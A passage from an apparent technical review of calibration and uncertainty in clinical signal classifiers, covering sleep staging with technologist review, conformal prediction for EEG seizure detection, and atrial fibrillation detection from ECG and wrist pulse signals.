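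The way the votes were collected may explain part of the gap. Each technologist corrected an automatic analysis from the same program, which probably made the ten scorings more alike than independent ones would have been. Using only ten votes also understates disagreement slightly. Two random draws pick the same vote one time in ten, and those draws always agree, so U for ten scorers averages only nine-tenths of its value for a very large panel. The threshold of 0.6 is also strict for votes. An even split between two stages gives U = 0.5, so an epoch can be grey only if at least three stages received votes.

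The extra flags did not cover all the epochs on which the scorers disagreed. Of the epochs classed as grey from the scorers' votes, the model flagged 54% of those that no scorer had marked as uncertain and 61% of those that at least one had. Temperature scaling could reduce the number of epochs to review by raising the model's confidence, but the model would then miss more of the grey ones.

Rusanen and colleagues see a trade-off between a fixed threshold and a fixed share of epochs. A threshold can mark more grey areas on a difficult night than on an easy one, but the number depends on calibration and can jump when the equipment changes. A fixed share keeps the workload steady whatever the calibration, for the reasons given earlier for seizure detectors, but it misses doubtful epochs on difficult nights and sends the technologist correctly scored ones on easy nights. Rusanen and colleagues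 suggest letting technologists adjust the setting for each recording, or calibrating the model separately for each type of recording. Separate calibration would keep the advantage of a threshold, though a clinic would need some scored nights from its own equipment to do it.

### What a technologist's review gained

All of these estimates assume a perfect reviewer. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (Kang, DeYoung and colleagues, 2021) tested a real reviewer on 20 nights. The classifier read a single EEG channel and flagged every epoch with an entropy above 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two stages. A registered technologist then scored the flagged epochs using all the channels, without seeing the automatic labels.

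Their abstract reports an average gain of 0.28 in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced every flagged label with the one from the original full scoring. The averages below, calculated from their results for each night, show how much the real review differed.

| | All 20 nights | 10 people without sleep apnea | 10 people with sleep apnea |
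|---|---|---|---|
| Share of epochs flagged | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Review time | 27 min | 22 min | 33 min |
| Kappa, automatic labels | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kappa after the technologist's review | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Kappa if every flagged epoch were corrected | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

On average, the review did not improve agreement. Agreement rose on 11 nights, fell on seven and stayed the same on two. On the worst night, the classifier flagged 81% of the epochs and kappa fell from 0.55 to 0.15. Without that night, the average gain in kappa is only about 0.015.

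The simulated figure is highest for the people with apnea mostly because the classifier flagged more than half of their epochs, and replacing that many labels with the reference labels is bound to bring the two scorings close together.

Kang and colleagues then restricted the review to flagged epochs where the doubt was between clinically important alternatives, such as REM and N3, and left out pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as wakefulness and N1. Kappa averaged 0.64 with this restriction. This is encouraging, but they chose the restriction after the unrestricted review had failed, so it needs a test on new patients.

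The most likely reason for the failure is that the reference was also scored by a human. Technologists can disagree on an ambiguous epoch, so the reviewer's label may be no closer to the reference than the software's. The review can therefore look useless by this measure even if the reviewer's choices were reasonable.

Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, accept that scorers differ and aim to match the physician responsible for the patient. They trained a second network to estimate how likely each label from U-Sleep, a widely tested staging network, was to be right. On recordings scored by two senior physicians whose work neither network was trained on, the second network separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.856. Reviewing less than 29% of epochs was enough to reach a kappa of 0.90. But the scores came from a clinical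 archive covering 2000 to 2021, so this figure, like the 0.83 in the table, appears to depend on the assumption that a physician who reviewed an epoch again would give it the same label.

### Should the reviewer see the software's label?

Kang's technologist worked without suggestions. *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested how suggestions affect scoring. Sixteen technologists scored the same hour of one person's sleep, recorded simultaneously with standard and self-applied equipment. In some sessions, half of the epochs came with a suggested stage. The researchers attributed some suggestions to a human and others to AI, though a human had scored them all. They also made some suggestions wrong on purpose.

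| Accuracy against the majority | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | 85.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Self-applied equipment | 81.5% | 88.0% | 74.2% |

The supposed source of a suggestion had no significant effect on accuracy overall. For the self-applied recording, about 42% of the suggestions were wrong, and technologists were less accurate in sessions with suggestions (78.3%) than without them (81.5%). For the standard recording, where 32% were wrong, the difference was not significant. The test covered a single hour, and the majority scoring came from the sessions without suggestions on the standard equipment, which inflates the 85.4% figure.

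These error rates are close to those of the epochs a review system would flag. By the calculation above, aSAGA's label disagrees with the majority on about 36% of its grey epochs in patients with apnea. Showing the label on those epochs could therefore cancel much of the benefit of reviewing them. Kang and colleagues mention the compromise of showing the two most probable stages and letting the clinician choose.

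### Confidence in patients with Parkinson's disease

Confidence can also help researchers decide which epochs to leave out of an analysis. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* (Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues, 2026) adapts U-Sleep to people with these conditions. People with REM sleep behavior disorder act out their dreams, and many later develop Parkinson's disease. Doctors look for muscle activity during REM sleep, when muscles should be slack, and need at least five minutes of REM sleep to judge it. Wrongly labelled epochs can spoil this measurement, but leaving out some real REM sleep does little harm.

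Without a threshold, the human scorer agreed with 85.3% of the epochs that U-Sleep labelled as REM. Keeping only epochs with a REM probability above 0.8 raised this to 95.6%, and 96% of the people still had five minutes of REM left. Strøm and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was arbitrary, but the gain is large for a step that adds no reading time.

Average confidence also tracked accuracy from night to night. In 339 recordings, it explained 40% of the variation in kappa between U-Sleep and the human scorer (R² = 0.40), and kappa was about 0.011 higher for each additional percentage point of confidence. A clinic could use average confidence to choose which nights to review more closely.

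A correlation does not establish calibration. If U-Sleep's confidence were 20 percentage points lower on every night, R² would still be 0.40, but the stated probabilities would be badly wrong. The correlation also uses nightly averages, which can be informative about a night even when the probabilities for its individual epochs are poor.

The averages are better evidence. U-Sleep's mean confidence was 0.80 and its mean accuracy was 0.82, so overall it was neither very overconfident nor very underconfident on these patients. But comparing averages amounts to computing an expected calibration error (ECE) with a single bin, so overconfidence in some stages can cancel underconfidence in others.

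When U-Sleep and the original scorer agreed poorly on a night (a kappa below 0.6), Strøm and colleagues asked a second person to score the recording blind. The two humans had an average kappa of 0.49, slightly below the 0.52 between U-Sleep and the original scorer. As in Kang's study, having one more person score such nights might change many labels without showing which are right.

### The missing figures for N1

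Calibration by stage would be most useful for N1, but few N1 figures have been published. *StableSleep* (2025), which adapts a single-channel model to each new sleeper, reports an overall ECE of about 0.08, with mild underconfidence in the middle of the range. Calibration for N1 could be far worse without changing the overall ECE much. In the 56 apnea patients, about 4.5% of aSAGA's labels were N1, and half of those were right. If its confidence in them had averaged 0.71, the gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would have added only 0.009 to the ECE.

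The value of 0.71 is realistic. *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) reports a mean confidence of 0.712 for N1 and between 0.849 and 0.916 for the other stages. The paper presents this as confirmation that N1 is the most ambiguous stage for its classifier. It makes sense that confidence is lowest for N1, but it may still be too high. If a classifier's N1 labels were correct only as often as aSAGA's, its mean N1 confidence would need to be near 0.5 to be calibrated.

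*How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* (2026) tests sleep staging without EEG, using signals such as heartbeat and breathing. The model's confidence averaged 0.63 on N1 epochs, and about a third of them passed a cut-off of 0.7. The F1 score for N1, which combines the share of N1 epochs found with the share of N1 labels that were right, stayed below 0.20. The paper calls this confidence appropriately low, but it looks too high for a stage the model classifies so poorly. However, grouping epochs by their true stage can make even a calibrated model look overconfident, as with the seizure detectors.

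Kang's classifier had a worse problem with N1, because its entropy was higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. For N1, the correct epochs averaged 1.32 bits and the wrong ones 1.11, whereas over all stages the correct epochs had the lower entropy (0.63 against 1.07 bits). A 1-bit threshold would therefore tend to send correct N1 labels to the technologist and let more of the wrong ones through. Recalibration could not fix this if it kept the epochs in the same order of uncertainty.

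Combining models improves the ranking of epochs for review. In *SLEEPYLAND*, Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025) averaged the outputs of three types of network and found that disagreement among the networks predicted where human scorers would disagree, with an AUROC of 0.828. However, the ensemble's average F1 score for N1 ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 across the collections it was trained on.

Some users could avoid the problem by using fewer sleep stages. When Strøm and colleagues merged N1 and N2 into one stage of light sleep, the F1 score for the merged stage was 0.88, compared with 0.52 for N1 alone. To assess a patient for sleep apnea, for example, it may be enough to tell sleep from wakefulness, and reviewers could then skip every epoch where the only doubt is between N1 and N2. They would still need to check epochs where the doubt is between N1 and wakefulness, because these affect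 the total sleep time.

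## Seizure confidence in new patients and poor recordings

When the sleep-staging program aSAGA switched from standard to forehead electrodes, it flagged four times as many doubtful epochs as the scorers' votes did. The input to a seizure detector changes in a similar way with almost every new patient. Developers fit a correction such as temperature scaling on one group of people, and it stays accurate for another group only if a given raw score is right equally often in both.

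How often a score is right can depend on the patient, the recording hardware, the expert readers and the base rate. *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning* describes how EEG varies between people and within one person over time. A rhythm that accompanies seizures in one patient may be ordinary drowsiness in another. *Assessing the robustness of deep learning based brain age prediction models* (2025), which covers five EEG collections, notes that differences in recording hardware can also make predictions considerably worse. If one hospital's readers are stricter than another's, the same probability can be right at the first and too low at the second, even when the signal is the same. Base rates also differ, with the effects described earlier for balanced training.

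*Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) reports an example of this drift. The researchers chose an alarm threshold that met a target of 1.0 false alarm per hour on held-out development data, but it produced an average of 1.25 per hour on 24 patients the model had not seen.

Some tests on new patients are also easier than real use. Seoni and colleagues kept the test child out of the training data, but they rescaled the test signals using the average and spread of the whole test set, which a hospital could not calculate until the recording was over.

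### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network's probabilities alone and outputs a set of labels. The set should contain the true label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

1. Run the network on n labelled cases that it did not train on. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad mistake.
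2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and output all those at or below the cut-off.

With 99 held-out cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.72, a label passes when its probability is at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

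| Seizure | Periodic discharges | Other | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Seizure |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Seizure or periodic discharges |
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Any of the three |

A set can also be empty. If the cut-off were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60, and the last two segments would get no label.

The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. Put the new case's score (for its true label) together with the 99 others. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It passes the cut-off if it takes one of the first 90, which has a probability of 90%. In general, if no two scores are tied,

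1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Nothing in this argument requires the network to be calibrated, or even good. A poor network simply produces larger sets.

The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A new hospital or a different amplifier can break this assumption, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each label is can also break it. It recommends recalibrating on labelled cases from the new setting.

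*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a severe failure of this kind in kidney disease models. When the models were applied to a different patient population, their conformal coverage was 22–25%, against a target of 90%. Two of them still gave nearly every patient a single label, which suggested certainty, but those labels were wrong about three times in four. The paper suggests tracking conformal coverage to detect such shifts. This is a good use of the method, but a hospital needs its own labelled cases to calculate coverage.

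### What an average of 90% allows

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which the sets are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, so conformal coverage is still 90%. Similarly, if seizures fill 5% of segments, the program described earlier that always answers "no seizure" has a conformal coverage of 95%, even though it misses every seizure. Developers can reduce this risk by computing a separate cut-off for each class, provided they have enough seizure examples. No method can guarantee the target coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions.

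The guarantee also averages over the held-out cases that a developer happens to collect. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a clinic would calibrate once and use the same cut-off for many patients. When they repeatedly calibrated a tissue-image classifier to a 90% target, using a different sample of ten cases each time, 19% of the calibrations gave a conformal coverage below 85%. With 99 cases, the chance of falling below 85% is about 6%, by the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates. With 1,000, conformal coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%.

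### Many segments from few patients

The 900 four-second segments in a one-hour recording are not 900 exchangeable cases, because segments from one person resemble one another. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives repeated observations on each patient as an example of data for which ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee.

The method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) treats the patients as exchangeable with one another, and the segments as exchangeable only within each patient. With K held-out patients, each gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that patient's segments. The last 1/(K + 1) belongs to the new patient, whose scores are unknown, so the method counts them as infinitely high. As a result, for a 90% target the cut-off has to sit higher among the known scores, at the fraction

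0.9 × (K + 1)/K

With 19 calibration patients, a 90% coverage target puts the conformal cut-off at the 94.7% quantile of the scores. With nine patients, the cut-off is the highest score, and with fewer than nine, every prediction set contains every label. Recording more hours from the same patients does not help. Many EEG studies have only a few dozen patients, so a valid guarantee would often require large prediction sets. The guarantee would also apply only to new patients from the same population, and only on average across them.

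### Personalized cut-offs for EEG

Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, tested conformal prediction on two public collections from Temple University Hospital. They call the task seizure classification, but neither collection has a "seizure" label. TUEV has six types of event: spikes and sharp waves, two kinds of periodic discharges, eye movements, other artifacts, and background. TUAB has only normal and abnormal recordings. They trained a network called ContraWR five times from different random starts and compared four methods:

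- Standard conformal prediction uses one cut-off for everyone.
- Covariate weighting gives more weight to held-out segments that resemble the new data.
- The clustering method sorts the held-out segments into groups and takes the cut-off from the group nearest to the new segment.
- The neighbourhood method computes a new cut-off for each segment from the held-out segments most similar to it.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe the last two as personalized. They ran every method twice, once on a random split of the data and once on a patient split. In the random split, they shuffled all the segments together before dividing them, so the same patient could appear in training, calibration and testing. In the patient split, the test patients were all new.

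The best result came from the random split of TUEV, with a target of 80%.

| Method | Conformal coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53% | 0.90 |
| Neighbourhood | 87% | 1.22 |

The neighbourhood method's coverage was 34 percentage points higher than the standard method's, and its sets contained about a third of a label more per segment on average. Larger sets do not explain all of the gain. A set can contain at most one true label, so dividing coverage by average set size gives the share of labels that were right, which was about 59% for the standard method and 71% for the neighbourhood method. The standard method's sets averaged 0.90 labels, so at least a tenth of them were empty.

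But the 53% is suspiciously low, because shuffling the segments makes the held-out and test cases exchangeable, and standard conformal prediction should then have reached about 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates treat a deviation too large to be chance as a sign of a faulty implementation, and Chatterjee and colleagues do not explain this one. Some of the 34 points may come from a baseline that performed worse than it should have.

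All four methods fell well short of the target for new patients on TUEV, and their results varied widely between the five training runs. The shortfall on TUAB was smaller. Covariate weighting did no better than the standard method in either split. This is because it relies on estimating how much more common each kind of segment is in the new data, which is unreliable when segments have many features. The neighbourhood method produced smaller sets than the standard method for new patients, and Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the neighbourhood method had become too strict.

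The held-out segments in the patient split came from the same group of patients as the training segments. If some patients supplied both, the held-out segments would have been unusually easy for the network to classify, which would make every cut-off too strict for new patients.

### What a clinic would need from the new patient

In principle, any clinic could run the neighbourhood method, because it needs only the new patient's segment and a library of labelled segments from other people. In the random split, however, the library also held labelled segments from the test patients, and a segment's closest neighbours were probably often from the same recording. The gain may therefore depend on having labelled EEG from the patient being tested.

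A clinic could have an expert label the first hour of a new patient's days-long recording, but that hour may contain no seizures. *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting* reports a significant improvement from calibrating on a single seizure from each new patient. The paper acknowledges that this requirement excludes people at high risk who have not yet had a seizure. The approach could work in a monitoring unit, which often records several seizures from a patient with known epilepsy. It would be much less useful in intensive care, where clinicians often don't know whether the patient is having seizures at all.

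A single patient's labels are also too few to use alone. One 60-second seizure gives 15 four-second segments, all from the same event. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) combine a small sample from the new group with data from earlier groups. They use half of the sample to adjust the scores to the new group and add the other half to the calibration data. Their guarantee assumes that observations within a group are independent draws from one unchanging source, but an EEG changes as the patient falls asleep. They tested the method on simulations and American income data, so its value for EEG is unknown.

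### A ceiling on confidence for poor signals

Loose electrodes and muscle activity can make a recording unlike anything in the calibration data, even if the patient is familiar. *CLSP-REQA*, the seizure prediction system described earlier, also scores the quality of each 10-second window. Its intended use is to control an implanted stimulator, where a false alarm caused by noise could trigger unnecessary stimulation. If p is the predicted probability of a seizure and q is the quality, from 0 to 1, the final confidence c is

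- p, if q is above 0.8
- p × q^1.5, if q is above 0.5 and up to 0.8
- p × q or 0.3, whichever is lower, if q is 0.5 or less

The paper compares this rule with two corrections learned from data, using children the model was not trained on. The last column gives the highest confidence for any window among the tenth of windows with the lowest quality scores.

| Correction | ECE | Brier score | Highest confidence in the worst tenth |
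|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 0.207 | 0.995 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.057 | 0.200 | 0.943 |
| Isotonic regression on p and q | 0.046 | 0.193 | 0.815 |
| Quality rule with a ceiling | 0.052 | 0.191 | 0.300 |

Temperature scaling nearly halved the average error but still allowed a confidence of 0.943 on a very poor signal. It ignores signal quality, so a temperature of about 1.9 would lower 0.995 to 0.943 whether the window was clean or full of noise. Isotonic regression took quality into account, but its highest confidence was still 0.815. The ceiling's slightly better Brier score is well within the variation between runs.

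The argument for a ceiling is that it can work on unfamiliar noise, whereas a learned correction can only reflect the noise in its held-out recordings. However, the ceiling works only if the quality score detects the noise. When the researchers added six kinds of artificial noise to clean windows, the score fell steadily as the noise increased. On ordinary recordings, its correlation with an independent quality measure was 0.67, so the two often disagreed. The table cannot show noisy windows that the score missed, because the same score defines the worst tenth.

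The single highest confidence value is also weak evidence of danger, because the window with a confidence of 0.995 may have preceded a seizure. It would be more useful to know how often the high-confidence predictions on poor signals were right.

The ceiling can also suppress correct warnings. Signal quality was almost unrelated to whether a seizure was coming, and the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the windows preceded one. About half of the poor-quality windows should therefore have preceded a seizure, yet none could have a confidence above 0.3. The rule treats an unreadable signal as a sign that a seizure is unlikely. In the child whom the paper uses as an illustration, quality stayed near 0.5 before the seizure. The rule would then limit confidence to about 0.35, whatever the network's output, while the system recommends immediate intervention only at 0.8 or more.

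The ceiling makes more sense as a limit on what the stimulator may do than as a probability. *CLSP-REQA* outputs p and q separately and raises a warning when quality is low, so a developer could calibrate p from data, block stimulation when q is low, and show the warning to a person. The researchers chose the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 themselves. Moderate changes to them had little effect on the ranking of windows, but all the recordings came from hospital archives, where the noise may be milder than in daily life.

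### Noise that silences a detector

A ceiling on seizure probability guards only against false alarms. It doesn't help when noise hides a seizure, because the probability is then already low. In their audit of seizure detectors, Mohammadi and Zarei added slow electrical noise of up to 200 microvolts to the Temple recordings to imitate poor electrode contact. The share of seizures detected fell from 57% to 6% for SeizureTransformer, a large network, and from 58% to 3% for EEGNet. False alarms fell to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would have noticed only that there were fewer alarms.

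Both detectors divide each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording. Noise inflates that number, so the division shrinks the EEG by a factor of

g = 1/√(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and σₛ that of the EEG. Later filtering removes most of the slow noise, but the seizure waves stay small. At 200 microvolts, the typical factor was 0.27 for SeizureTransformer and 0.15 for EEGNet.

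Mohammadi and Zarei measured certainty by how closely five dropout runs agreed, with 1 meaning that all five gave the same answer. As the noise made SeizureTransformer stop detecting seizures, its average certainty rose from 0.975 to about 0.999. Some of this rise is expected, since runs that all detect nothing agree with one another. But in some of the noise tests, certainty also rose during the seizures themselves, by up to 0.07, as the runs agreed more closely in classifying them as background.

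Excluding deliberate attacks on the detectors, detection became materially worse in 34 of the tests with dropout. Certainty fell in 13 of these, mostly after changes to filtering or digitization, and rose in 20, mostly after added noise or lost electrodes. A hospital that deferred segments based on dropout disagreement alone would probably accept many of the missed seizures as confident negatives, although the noise was synthetic and the certainty figures come from ten patients per collection. Mohammadi and Zarei recommend filtering the signal before rescaling it and using a measure of spread that extreme values do not distort.

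## Atrial fibrillation in intensive-care, Holter and 12-lead ECGs

Movement and loose electrodes disturb ECGs as well as EEGs, and they can hide the signs that distinguish atrial fibrillation (AF) from a normal rhythm. In a normal ("sinus") rhythm, each heartbeat appears on the ECG as a small bump, the P wave, followed by a tall spike, the QRS complex. The P wave comes from the atria, the upper chambers of the heart. In AF the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P wave disappears and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals.

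Other rhythms and artifacts can look much like AF. Frequent extra beats also make the rhythm irregular, and muscle tremor can hide the P waves or imitate the fine ripple that AF produces between beats. Some studies count atrial flutter, a related rhythm, as AF. Most detectors also work from very short segments. At 70 beats a minute, a ten-second segment holds about 12 beats.

### A network that learned from another network's labels

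AF is common in intensive care, but staff can miss short episodes. In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022) wanted to find such episodes in years of stored ECG from the intensive care unit at Kingston General Hospital in Ontario, but they had no labels to train on.

To get labels, the researchers first trained a network on a public collection of labelled diagnostic ECGs. They ran it on 84,614 ten-second segments from 1,043 Kingston patients, and it labelled 34% of the segments as AF. They then trained a second network on these labels alone, and a third on the same labels with a cleaning step called confident learning, which regularly removes segments whose label is probably wrong. For example, if the segments labelled AF have an average AF probability of 0.8, a segment labelled sinus rhythm with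 an AF probability of 0.9 is a candidate for removal.

For the test, critical care physicians labelled one segment from each of 984 patients. They found 746 segments of sinus rhythm and 123 of AF or flutter. They abstained on 87 (9%), all but two because of noise. Chen and colleagues discarded the other 28 segments, which showed pacemaker rhythms and other arrhythmias.

They tried two ways of making the probabilities more cautious. Monte Carlo dropout varies the network and keeps the signal the same. Test-time augmentation runs the network on several copies of a segment, here each with a random 10% of the signal blanked out, and averages the probabilities. If the probability changes a lot depending on which part is missing, the label is uncertain.

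Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for AF, followed by the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Network | Neither | Dropout | Test-time augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on diagnostic ECGs | 0.62 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.16 | 0.58 / 0.16 |
| Trained on the first network's labels | 0.53 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.05 |
| The same, with label cleaning | 0.63 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.06 | 0.67 / 0.06 |

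Dropout improved the F1 score more. In the network without label cleaning, it raised the share of AF segments detected from 54% to 72%. Neither method consistently gave a lower ECE, and differences of 0.01 mean little with only 123 AF segments.

The larger improvement came from training on Kingston's own ECGs. The first network found 89% of the AF segments, but only 47% of its AF labels were right. It labelled about 27% of the test segments as AF, while physicians labelled 14%. Its probabilities were less accurate than assigning every segment an AF probability of 14%, which would produce a Brier score of 0.12 and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.41. The network scored 0.14 and 0.73. The two networks that learned from its labels had Brier scores between 0.08 and 0.10.

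Oddly, the later networks did better than the first network, which supplied their training labels. Chen and colleagues point out that the later networks' lower AF probabilities suit an intensive care unit, where sinus rhythm is far more common. But the networks can't have learned this from labels that were 34% AF. Perhaps many of the first network's mistakes followed no consistent pattern, so the later networks did not learn to repeat them.

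Calibration was worse on noisy segments than the overall ECE suggests. The physicians marked 27% of the segments as noisy, and on these the network with label cleaning had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.19. The table also excludes the 87 segments on which the physicians abstained. With dropout, the networks' uncertainty differed significantly between these segments and sinus rhythm, but Chen and colleagues did not test how many of the 87 an uncertainty cut-off would flag.

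Two other features made the test easier than ordinary use. The later networks were trained on segments from all 1,043 patients, including other ECG from the patients in the test. The 28 discarded segments included rhythms that a detector on a ward would have to distinguish from AF.

### Eleven methods on Holter recordings

A Holter monitor is a portable ECG recorder that a patient wears for a day or more. Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, compared 11 uncertainty methods on the same 18-layer network. They trained and tested the networks on two public collections, Long-Term AF (84 patients) and IRIDIA-AF (152 patients), and kept each patient's segments in only one part of the data. They also tested the networks trained on Long-Term AF on a third collection, MIT-BIH AF (23 patients).

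Several of the methods are cheaper forms of the ensemble:

- A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at different points in a single training run.
- A batch ensemble has four members that share most of their weights, each with a small adjustment of its own.
- A packed ensemble divides one network into four smaller ones that run side by side.

The Laplace method uses a single network and treats the weights in its last layer as uncertain. The table shows ECE for six of the 11 methods. The last column is derived from the published sensitivity and specificity.

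| Method | Long-Term AF | IRIDIA-AF | MIT-BIH AF (outside test) | Accuracy in the outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.230 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 81% |
| Dropout | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.149 | 71% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.092 | 0.054 | 0.141 | 72% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.081 | 74% |
| Batch ensemble | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.098 | 72% |
| Packed ensemble | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.097 | 72% |
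| Laplace | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.152 | 81% |

Rahman and colleagues favour the packed and batch ensembles, which were accurate, well calibrated on familiar data and quick to run. The packed ensemble's ECE of 0.007 on Long-Term AF is remarkably low, but that test set contains only about 116 hours of ECG, equivalent to five day-long recordings. On IRIDIA-AF, where the test set is more than ten times as long, the ECEs of all four ensembles were within 0.01 of one another.

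In the outside test, the packed ensemble's ECE rose to 0.097 and its specificity fell from 99% to 58%. Specificity ranged from 58% to 76% across all methods. At those rates, a detector would label six to ten hours of a 24-hour recording as AF in a person without it.

The two most accurate versions in the outside test also had the highest ECE. A hospital that chose the snapshot ensemble for its calibration would give up about six percentage points of accuracy compared with the plain network. (The results also list an ECE of 0.010 for a method called Stein variational gradient descent. The text names the snapshot ensemble's 0.081 as the lowest, so the 0.010 is probably a misprint.)

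Rahman and colleagues describe the plain network as strongly overconfident on Long-Term AF, where its ECE was 0.230, but this is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 93.4% on the same segments. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the overconfidence in any bin can be no larger than the share of wrong labels. Over the whole test, overconfidence can therefore add at most 0.066 to the ECE, and at least 0.164 must come from underconfidence. This underconfidence may result from training with focal loss, which gives less weight to segments that the network already classifies confidently and so does less to raise its confidence further.

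The packed ensemble's published NLL of 0.438 is also puzzling, because a detector with 99.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.007 would normally have an NLL of about 0.03. The ranking of the methods needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### Which method flags errors best?

Rahman and colleagues also let each detector reject segments below a confidence cut-off, which they varied from 0.55 to 0.95. The packed and batch ensembles rejected the fewest segments and had the highest F1 scores on the rest.

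This does not show that they were best at flagging errors, because the packed ensemble had an F1 score of 0.996 before it rejected anything and so had almost no errors to find. A method that starts with a high score can finish with one even if the segments it rejects are no more likely to be wrong than the ones it keeps. The test used only Long-Term AF. The outside data, where about a quarter of the labels were wrong, would have been a much better test of which method's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones.

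Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, use a fairer measure. They reject ECGs from most to least uncertain and track how the model's performance on the rest improves. They then do the same with a perfect ordering, which rejects the model's actual mistakes first, and measure the area between the two curves. A smaller area means that the ordering by uncertainty is closer to perfect. Because each model is compared with a perfect ordering of its own errors, higher accuracy gives a model much less of an advantage.

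### When two measures of calibration disagree

The next results come from optical pulse signals rather than ECGs. A photoplethysmography sensor in a watch or ring shines light into the skin and measures how the amount that returns changes with each heartbeat. The signal can show an irregular pulse, but it can't show whether P waves are absent, which is the other main sign of AF.

Bench and colleagues used 25-second segments from a wrist device. One of their two networks gave these results:

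| Version | ECE | Uncertainty calibration error | Variation calibration error | AF segments found | Other segments labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.307 | 67% | 77% |
| Dropout | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.185 | 54% | 86% |
| Dropout and temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.143 | 0.103 | 54% | 86% |
| Dropout and isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.124 | 0.086 | 36% | 95% |

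Dropout with isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.122 to 0.048 but raised the uncertainty calibration error (UCE) from 0.060 to 0.124. The other network showed the same pattern.

The two measures disagree because they compare different things. ECE compares confidence with accuracy. UCE compares the error rate with the entropy of the probabilities, which Bench and colleagues halve when there are two classes:

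UCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |err(Bₘ) − ½H(Bₘ)|

Here err(Bₘ) is the share of wrong labels in bin m, and H(Bₘ) is the average entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Halving the entropy makes it match the error rate when the network is completely unsure, because the entropy is then 1 and half of the labels are wrong. The two also match when the network is certain and always right, but not between these extremes, even if the network is perfectly calibrated.

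If a calibrated model gives labels a confidence of 0.90, 10% of them are wrong and ECE shows no gap. The entropy is 0.47, and UCE compares half of that, 0.23, with the error rate, which gives a gap of 0.13. For UCE to show no gap, 23% of the labels would have to be wrong, and ECE would then show overconfidence of 0.13. A somewhat overconfident model can therefore have a better UCE than a calibrated one, and a correction that removes overconfidence can make UCE worse.

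The variation calibration error in the table avoids this problem by converting each bin's error rate into an entropy before comparing it with the predicted entropy. Both this measure and the ECE show that isotonic regression improved the network's calibration. The rise in UCE is therefore not good evidence that isotonic regression made the probabilities worse.

A second disagreement is more relevant to how the detector would behave in use. When Bench and colleagues calculated ECE separately for true AF segments and the rest, isotonic regression raised it from 0.222 with dropout alone to 0.338 for AF, and from 0.023 to 0.229 for the other segments. They conclude that such corrections improve overall calibration at the expense of the individual classes.

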